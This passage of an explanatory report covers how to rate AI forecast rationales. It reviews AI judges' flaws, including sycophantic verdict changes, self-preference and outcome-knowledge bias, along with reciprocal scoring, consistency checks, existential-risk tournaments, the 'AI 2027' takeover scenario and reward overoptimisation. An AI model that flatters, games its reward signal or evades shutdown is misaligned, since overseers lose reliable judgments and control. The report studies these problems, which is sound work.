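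When people scored 170 of the predictions with the same rubric, their scores differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. That is reassuring about large gaps between models, such as the one between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, but the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain because it is only about half a point. Agreement with people also doesn't show that the judge's scores track accuracy, since people's own ratings may have little to do with it. Five models are far too few to show whether better-scored reasoning comes with better forecasts.

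An organisation that wants to use the markers on AI-written text should therefore retest them on resolved forecasts from the models it uses. To detect a correlation of .16 reliably, it would need about 300 forecasts, preferably each on a different question. It should try the published weights first, and refit them if they fail. It should repeat the test when it changes models, because a new model may write in a different style without forecasting any differently.

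### Inconsistency between runs

An AI judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each with identical instructions and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with the original articles, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. In the conversation task, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

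Taking the majority verdict of three runs slightly improved one model's accuracy on the summaries, from 69.8% to 72.3%. If its mistakes had been independent from run to run, the majority would have been right about 78% of the time, so most of the mistakes must have been ones it tended to repeat. Making the model give its single most likely answer every time made it perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate, at 69.3%.

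Small changes to the instructions have a similar effect. Karvetski and colleagues found that 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores on the Explanation Quality Markers stayed the same when they shuffled the sixty definitions, and 82% stayed the same when they asked it to return scores without the patterns' names.

An organisation can check an AI judge's consistency, though not its accuracy, by having it score 100 rationales three times, and once more with the criteria in a different order. It should then use the average or majority score for each rationale, and treat two rationales as tied if their scores differ by less than the same rationale's scores usually differ between runs.

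The reported score may also leave out some of what the model has picked up. Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activity, and these predictions usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. For fluency, one judge's scores disagreed with the experts more than would be expected by chance (alpha −0.42), while predictions from its internal activity reached 0.58. This method requires expert ratings and access to the model's internal activity, so people who use a company's closed model can't apply it.

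### Openness to persuasion

An AI judge should change its verdict in response to a better argument, but not merely because a better writer makes the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in each case, so competent lawyers could defend either side.

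Four language models served as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of every case. Another 20 set-ups, which were different models or the same models with different settings, served as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided who should win. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won about half its cases if the writer made no difference.

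Which model wrote an argument affected the decisions of all 20 AI judges. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments put it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

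Some of this persuasion was legitimate. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, that advocate beat an identical one without the summary in all eight match-ups, by margins from very narrow (51%) to clear (68%). The content of an argument therefore has some effect, though mostly a small one.

Changing the order of the two sides reversed 11% to 58% of verdicts, depending on the model. The highest rate came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, a small model that had seemed the hardest to persuade. A judge that tossed a coin would also reverse about half its verdicts and appear unaffected by skilled advocacy, so resistance to persuasion is a good sign only if the judge can tell a strong argument from a weak one.

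Judges also changed their verdicts when given an argument for only one side. The researchers first asked for a verdict on the facts alone and then supplied an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when the argument came in a new conversation, but in 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier answer. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy. If the mining lawyer corrects the mineral Y rationale, the organisation should therefore put her correction into a new prompt instead of adding it to the conversation that contains the old score.

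To check whether persuasive writing unduly sways the judge, the organisation can give two models of different ability the same notes and the same 30% forecast and ask each to write the rationale. The judge compares the two texts in both orders, and a text counts as the winner only if it wins both times. Suppose there are 50 such winners and the stronger writer produced 34 of them. If the writer made no difference, the expected number would be 25, so z is 9 / 3.54, or about 2.5. A subject expert should then read a sample of the winning texts, in case the stronger writer explained the evidence better and deserved to win.

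### Penalties for hedging

AI judges tend to mark down text that expresses uncertainty, according to a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues cited in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). This is a serious fault when judging forecasts, because a rationale for a 30% probability should sound uncertain.

A rater may be right to penalize hedging somewhat in human writing. In the ACE data, words such as "could" and "might" were associated with slightly worse forecasts and received a small negative weight, perhaps because people use them when they have little evidence. But a language model may write "might" out of habit, and a developer can remove that habit without improving the model's forecasts.

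The organisation can also audit an AI judge with the matched pairs used for human raters, which contain a plain and a hedged version of each rationale. It needs many different rationales, because running one pair 200 times only measures how the judge rates that pair. If the rated model's hedged and unhedged forecasts prove equally accurate, a preference for either style is unjustified.

Letting the judge reason before it answers may reduce such effects. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a model with its thinking mode on was less affected by every bias tested, including biases towards longer answers and towards a supposed majority opinion. But in the legal experiment, several of the smaller models were more easily swayed by a strong advocate when they reasoned at greater length.

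### Preference for its own style

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises research finding that AI judges often favour text from their own family of models and prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones. Favouring their own family is a particular problem for forecasts because the same few companies make both the forecasting models and the judges.

Labels giving an answer's author or date can also influence a judge. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to answers and found that judges most preferred those labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. Removing names and dates prevents the labels from influencing a judge, but the judge may still favour a familiar style.

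Access to the evidence doesn't fully protect a judge from such cues. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge with tools confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly. It still lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 after reading a false note that an expert had found a problem.

To test for a preference for its own style, an organisation can have two models write rationales and then judge both sets without labels. Suppose the average scores are:

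| Judge | Texts by model A | Texts by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Model B | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Model A prefers its own texts by 0.4 and model B prefers its own by 0.2. The combined preference is:

(4.2 − 3.8) − (3.9 − 4.1) = 0.6

A real difference in quality would cancel out of this sum, because both judges would score the better model's texts higher. The 0.6 doesn't show which judge is more biased, so the organisation should add a judge from another company and, once the questions resolve, compare all the judges' scores with the forecasts' accuracy. Having one model rewrite every rationale in the same plain style before judging can also help, as long as someone checks that the rewriting hasn't changed the arguments.

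### Knowledge of the outcome

Like a human rater, an AI judge that knows what happened may reward the reasoning that led to the right answer. *BiasScope* (2026) describes the closely related fallacy-oversight bias, in which a judge scores flawed reasoning highly when its conclusion is correct and sound reasoning poorly when its conclusion is wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also lists this bias. If a judge's scores for forecasts already reflect the outcome, their correlation with accuracy is circular and will appear however badly the judge assesses reasoning.

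This is a concern for the ACE results because the tournament ended in 2015 and GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so the data could include many of the outcomes. One question was whether talks on North Korea's nuclear programme would resume before 2014. They didn't, and if that fact was in the training data, GPT-4o could easily have rated a 2% forecast as well aligned with its rationale.

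Team Dynamics is the better evidence for this reason, since its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, almost two years after GPT-4o's training data ended. The forecast-level correlation fell only from .19 to .16, so memory of the outcomes can't account for most of the markers' success. We can't tell how much of the small drop it explains, because the questions, forecasters and scoring rule changed too. Rescoring the same rationales with a newer model could bring the problem back, because its training data may cover that summer.

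Asking a judge whether it remembers an event is not a good enough safeguard. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 past events from a prediction market. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category. But almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was wrong, and false memories can bias ratings just as true ones can.

Telling the judge to ignore what it knows may not work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied a similar problem, in which seeing an earlier score influenced the judges' own scores. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case where the paper tested them.

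An organisation can use questions that are still open to measure how much knowing the outcome changes a judge's ratings. It tells the judge in one run that X restricted exports of mineral Y and in another that X did not, and each time asks it to rate the same rationale for a 70% forecast. If the judge gives the rationale 4.3 in the first run and 2.9 in the second, knowing the outcome can change its rating by 1.4 points. It is safest to use a judge whose training data end before the questions resolve, turn off its web search, and save its scores with a date before anyone knows the answers.

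## Rating claims that no event will soon settle

An organisation can check its raters' judgments of the mineral Y forecast against the outcome. It cannot yet do this for the 2050 cartel scenario, and it never can for the claim that a stockpile would change what X does. When there is no outcome to check, researchers have tried using other skilled people's forecasts, the consistency of a forecaster's own probabilities with each other, and early events that bear on the long-term claim. Each of these substitutes depends on an assumption that can fail.

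### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward good forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve. An organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

Suppose forecasters are asked how likely X would be to restrict exports if the analyst's government built a stockpile immediately. (The word "immediately" makes this a causal question instead of a conditional one, because forecasters don't have to consider why the government built the stockpile.) One forecaster does her research and estimates 22%. If she expects the other group to be skilled and diligent and to find similar evidence, 22% is also her best guess of its median, so she earns the most by reporting what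 she believes.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other have less reason to work carefully if they expect the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million by careful modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If everyone writes 0, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, and the same is true if everyone writes 500 million. The careful answer is the only stable one if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person always does the work, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. The last condition is doubtful for forecasts about the distant future, because careful people often disagree widely about it.

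The method can also discourage people from using rare knowledge. If the mining lawyer thinks the other group will misread X's draft law, she should predict that group's mistaken median. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, which may be more realistic for a detail of mining law, the chance that all of them miss it is about 61%.

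To discourage laziness, the researchers suggest that outside judges could score the forecasters' rationales for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. These scores would have the same problems as other ratings.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price and the temperature in Central Park. Each gave a middle estimate and two values on either side of it. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups offered $100 prizes for accuracy, for closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, or by lottery. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better.

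| Prizes went to | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five values |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery winners | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For middle estimates, rewarding closeness worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both did better than the lottery. For all five values, rewarding accuracy did slightly better (p = .03), but that measure is a poor guide because it adds up the squared distance of every value from the outcome. Someone who writes the same number five times can therefore score better than someone who gives an honest range.

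These questions were less than four weeks from resolving, and participants could look up plenty of past data. The experiment can't show whether skilled people converge on the right answer when they have never had feedback on similar questions.

The researchers' second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 11 policies and two combinations of them would change the total. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 correlated at .83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year, more than 40,000.

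The teams agreed, but their forecasts were inaccurate. Without new policies, the median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The ranking of policies could still be sound, because it depends on differences between forecasts. Later studies found, as the forecasters had predicted, that bans on large gatherings and contact tracing had relatively weak effects, but they found less support for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Both teams could read the same published models and news, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

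In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending the method to long-range scenarios and to judging how insightful an explanation is. Each member of one panel might predict the other panel's median score for the cartel scenario. This would encourage raters to set aside their personal tastes, but not tastes that everyone shares. If both panels like vivid stories, a rater does best by predicting a high score for a vivid story.

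### Checking whether probabilities fit together

An organisation can check whether an AI model's forecasts contradict each other before any outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that X will restrict exports and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that X won't. The probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. If the model would bet at those odds, a trader could charge it 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if X restricts exports and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if X doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10, pay out $1 whatever happened and keep 10 cents.

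Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit into a score. They imagine a market that adjusts its prices as people trade. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the score is:

inconsistency = −2 × ln(√(*p* × (1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*) × *q*))

For 50% and 60%, this gives −2 × ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01, which the researchers treat as the threshold for failing the check. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty. For example, 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they score about 0.06.

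Paleka and colleagues tested ten such rules on eight language models, some of them with more than one prompt. The most informative rule concerned conditional probabilities. A model that gives X's licensing law a 40% chance of passing, and a restriction a 50% chance if the law passes, must give a 20% chance to both happening. Models that broke this rule more badly had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of .92 on questions from forecasting websites and .71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were .60 and −.36, so the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate on the news questions.

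The .92 correlation is probably partly due to luck, since it was the best result from ten rules and a small group of models. More capable models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is weak evidence that a given model's consistent forecasts deserve more trust than its inconsistent ones.

A model that always answers 50% can satisfy some rules without knowing anything, because it never contradicts itself about opposites or reworded questions. It does break the conditional rule, because it gives 0.5 for the chance that two events both happen, when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its own answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they chose, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

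Consistency checks are better for rejecting forecasts than for approving them, because someone with a thoroughly mistaken view of the world can still give consistent probabilities. An organisation can check the cartel scenario by asking the model about each step and about the whole story in separate conversations. Suppose the model gives 50% to the first step, 40% to the second if the first happens, and 30% to the third if both do. These numbers imply a 6% chance for the whole story. If the model gives it 25%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

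### Choosing near-term signs of a long-term claim

Some events in the next few years should change what people think about 2050. Suppose an analyst gives the cartel scenario a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that three producers of Y will sign a joint export agreement by 2030. If they do, she will raise the 10% to 30%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. On average, learning whether the producers signed will change her estimate by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

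A more dramatic sign can be less useful. A full cartel treaty next year might raise her estimate to 60%, but if she gives the treaty only a 1% chance, finding out whether it was signed would change her estimate by about one percentage point on average.

In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute used this idea, which it calls value of information, to find questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their minds. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

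Even the best question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was about 6% as informative as learning whether extinction would happen. The best question from the platforms was 0.28% as informative.

The method assumes that people know how an event should change their minds, but they may not agree on the direction. In the *Conditional Trees* study, experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems seriously restricted people's rights or assets by 2030. In a related study by the same institute, people with similar views thought a series of AI disasters would make catastrophe less likely, because society would respond. The events differed and the samples were tiny, so the answers don't strictly conflict. Still, an organisation should have people write down both numbers beforehand, because otherwise either side could cite the same disaster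 as support for its view.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion or near-term accuracy could settle a disagreement about the distant future. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered money for persuasive rationales and for accurate predictions of other participants' views.

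The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put these at 9% and 1%. Few people changed their minds, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassment from a wrong forecast. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

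Some participants also blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and another wanted calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A smaller follow-up makes poor communication a less likely explanation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates credited public attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not the sceptics' arguments.

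The participants also looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 5%, to about 21.5 points.

The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. Rating arguments instead of conclusions may therefore not bring the two groups to agreement, since they would score the same reasoning differently even if they understood it equally well.

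The groups' forecasts for a longer period were closer. They gave median probabilities of 40% and 30% that AI would have severe effects, such as halving the population, within a thousand years. Much of their dispute was about timing, which a single plausibility score for "AI will be disastrous" would not show.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the organisers could check whether one side had been more accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they report that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

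The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. As yes-or-no forecasts, these would have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, so both groups were badly wrong. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024. They expected $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

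People's near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it gave no reason to trust either side's estimates more. The AI results should make readers more doubtful of forecasts that assume slow AI progress, but they don't settle how likely extinction is, because that also depends on whether advanced AI would be dangerous and how society would respond. Nobody yet knows whether people who forecast accurately two years ahead can also do so 80 years ahead.

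The organisers had hoped that measuring how well participants predicted other people's views would help. Those who predicted best gave lower estimates of every risk, which would favour the superforecasters if people who understand other participants also understand the risks better. No one can check whether they do until more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

### "AI 2027" as a story

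In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over its coding and then its research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. An organisation asked to rate the scenario for "plausibility" would have to combine at least four things: how well the story holds together, how good the forecasting models behind it are, how its early predictions turned out, and how it affects readers.

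The story is fairly coherent because each stage leads to the next. Better coding systems speed up research, and faster research produces better systems. But coherence doesn't make the whole sequence likely, and the added detail may make it seem likelier than it is.

The date in *AI 2027* wasn't the team's median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, explained that 2027 was the most likely single year and that the team kept it partly for convenience. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, it is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen in some other year. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

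### The models behind the story

One of the models used the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A version of the model assumed that horizons would keep doubling and that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes *d* months, the time for *n* doublings is:

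time = 10 × *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The doublings can't take longer than 10*d* months in total, however many there are. If *d* is 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

In 2025, a critic who had worked through the published code challenged this assumption in detail. One objection was that the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do at the start. If the target is a task that takes a person 2,000 hours, about a working year, the formula gives 31 months for a system that starts with a one-hour horizon and 37 months for one that starts with a one-minute horizon. With steady doubling every 4.5 months, the weaker system would need an extra 27 months instead of six or seven. The critic also found that there was little evidence for the 10% figure and that a graph the team had shared didn't match its model.

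The team had argued that horizon growth must eventually accelerate, because an AI that could do every task a person can would have no limit on its horizon. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how fast it would be. METR's measurements have since given the team some support, because horizons have recently doubled in less than the roughly seven months METR estimated in March 2025. However, a single change to a faster but steady rate could also explain this.

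The team accepted that the graph was wrong and published a new model in December 2025. The error makes a large difference to the scenario's track record. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), coding horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coding arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

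These problems with the model are a good reason to score the modelling separately from the scenario's date, since few readers will run the code and many will take its existence as a sign of rigour. The date could still be right, because a poor model can produce a correct date by luck and the team's forecasts also rested on judgement.

### Predictions that have resolved

The team graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. It concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. Some of the results were:

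| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. To its credit, the team averaged by category instead to keep computing power from dominating the result, although this made its own record look worse.

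Other choices also affect the ratings. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's assessment in autumn 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario. One of the team's lowest marks, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team explained that this mark mostly reflected a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, not slow growth since then.

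An organisation needs other forecasts of the same things to judge whether the scenario's predictions were unusually good. In a survey for 2025, forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while the scenario's revenue figure was close. Simply extending existing trends would be another useful comparison, because it did well in the tournament.

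The resolved predictions also barely test the scenario's main claim, that automated research will lead to superintelligence within about a year. Suppose a reader gives that claim a 20% chance. A successful prediction about revenue had an 80% chance of coming true if the claim is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The reader should then raise the 20% to only 25%:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

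The team's timelines have since lengthened, during 2025. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of the year, the project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

A reader who gave the scenario a lower rating in February because events were moving at 65% of the pace it predicted would have had reason to raise that rating a few months later, although the text hadn't changed. Ratings of such texts should therefore include the date they were made.

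### Whether a scenario shapes what it predicts

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, objected soon after publication that the team was making the outcome it feared more likely. A government that believes a race is inevitable may try harder to win it. Huang argued that the scenario made a frightening future seem unavoidable and obscured both its critical assumptions and the points where people could intervene.

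The team had presented the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and had offered prizes for alternatives. It had written a second ending in which OpenBrain slows down and humans keep control. This answers part of the objection, but both versions describe the same race until late 2027, so readers see few earlier chances to change course.

A more general reply is that a warning can prevent what it describes. If a forecast of an export restriction prompts diplomats to negotiate with X, the restriction becomes less likely. If it instead makes importers buy up mineral Y, X gains bargaining power and a restriction may become more likely. There seems to be no good evidence about which effect "AI 2027" has had. Accurate forecasts, even of a date in 2027, wouldn't refute Huang's claim about the scenario's effects, because her theory also predicts that the scenario could help to bring the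 event about.

Before publishing a scenario, an organisation can at least measure its effect on individual readers. It could randomly assign half of a test group to read the original and half to read a version that marks the main assumptions and the decisions that could change the outcome. Before and after reading, everyone would give a probability for the outcome and say which policies they support. If both versions raise the probability readers give but only the original raises support for racing ahead, the organisation has a reason to publish the marked version, regardless of how plausible raters find the story.

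## Training a model on the ratings

So far, the ratings have described texts that already exist. A developer can also use them to change what a model writes next.

### From paired preferences to a reward

Developers usually start with pairs. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. (If raters have only given scores from 1 to 5, the developer can treat the higher-scoring text as the winner.) The reward model gives every text a number, its reward, and training adjusts the reward model until these numbers predict the raters' choices. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also use. In its simplest form, it is:

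chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.4 to the dramatic rewrite of the mineral Y answer and 0.4 to the original. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, that a rater will prefer the rewrite. If 80 out of 100 raters choose the rewrite, 73% is too low, and training increases the difference towards 1.39, which corresponds to 80%.

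The formula doesn't include the 80 raters' reasons for choosing the rewrite. The reward model also has to score texts that nobody has rated, so it relies on features that winning texts have in common. If longer rationales usually win, it will give longer rationales higher scores.

Developers then use these rewards to train the model that writes the answers, a process called reinforcement learning. Often only the complete answer gets a score, and Pan and colleagues explain that this makes it hard to work out which steps deserve the credit. If rationales that open in X's mining ministry score well, training also reinforces everything else in them, including their probabilities.

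A developer can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between the reward model's score and the score it was meant to predict under this method and under training. Picking the highest-scoring answer is therefore a reasonable stand-in for training, and its effects are easier to calculate.

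### What choosing the best of 16 does

Suppose a model writes 16 rationales and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Any other feature rises by 1.77 times its correlation with the ratings. In the ACE tournament, ratings correlated with accuracy at .07 and with length at .62, so:

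rise in accuracy = 1.77 × .07 = 0.12 standard deviations

rise in length = 1.77 × .62 = 1.10 standard deviations

The developer wanted better forecasts but selected about nine times as strongly for length. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of answers, and for accuracy in Team Dynamics, where the correlation was .19. It gives all increases in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from | Rating | Accuracy (ACE) | Accuracy (Team Dynamics) | Length (ACE) |
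|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.56 |

Length here means the square root of the word count. If this square root averaged 11 with a standard deviation of 4, which would roughly fit the rated ACE rationales, choosing the best of 16 would lengthen a typical text from about 120 words to about 240.

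The calculation assumes normal distributions, linear relationships and a reward model that reproduces the average human rating exactly. Its correlations also come from texts that people wrote about many different questions. If one model's 16 answers about mineral Y all gave probabilities near 30%, choosing between them could hardly change the Brier score, though it could still double the length of the chosen answer.

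The straight-line assumption overstates how well the ACE raters' ratings track accuracy, because higher ratings went with clearly better forecasts only among the worst-rated third of rationales. If all the benefit comes from avoiding that third, choosing the highest-rated of four answers would provide almost all the gain in accuracy, because the chance of ending up with an answer from that third falls from 1 in 3 with one answer to 1 in 9 with two and 1 in 81 with four. Going from four answers to 16 would mostly make the chosen answer longer.

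In another way, though, 0.12 understates the benefit. It is measured against the spread of individual results, and much of that spread is luck. In the earlier invented example of forecasts about X's election, even a perfect rater's scores would correlate with the results at only .22. The ACE figure of .07 is about a third of that. If real forecasts contained as much luck as the invented ones, choosing the best of 16 would raise their quality, meaning the score they would earn on average, by:

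1.77 × .07 / .22 = 0.56 standard deviations

The Brier score improves by about 0.02 in that example under either measure, which is a larger share of the differences in quality than of the differences in results. The 0.56 depends on invented numbers, but the true figure must be above 0.12 because real outcomes contain some luck. Word counts contain no such luck, so comparing 0.12 with 1.10 exaggerates the imbalance, though even 0.56 is only about half of 1.10.

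### What more comparisons can and can't fix

A reward model can misjudge what raters like, and raters can like the wrong things. More data helps only with the first problem.

The first problem gets worse as training continues. Pan and colleagues point out that the model being trained produces texts less and less like those the raters saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small rewording creates a text the reward model has never scored, and can change the reward substantially. At some point the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimisation, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

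Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a given number of comparisons can take a model. In a simplified setting, where the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, they proved that the average gain can't exceed this many standard deviations:

√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K measures how far training has moved the model from its original answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For the best of 16, K is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, so the limit is 1.92, slightly above the actual 1.77. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and p is 1%, the second quantity is about 5.3, so the data would limit the gain only after training had moved the model much further from its original answers.

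The researchers then tested the square-root pattern using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices between answers. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

This experiment uses the large model's ratings as the correct answers, so the gains are in matching that model's preferences. If the ACE raters had compared a million pairs, the reward model would have copied their preference for length more closely.

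### Training for approval

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model on ratings of forecasts and then checked the model's new forecasts against events. The experiments below are about reading comprehension, programming, politics and advertising, so any conclusion drawn from them about forecasts is an inference.

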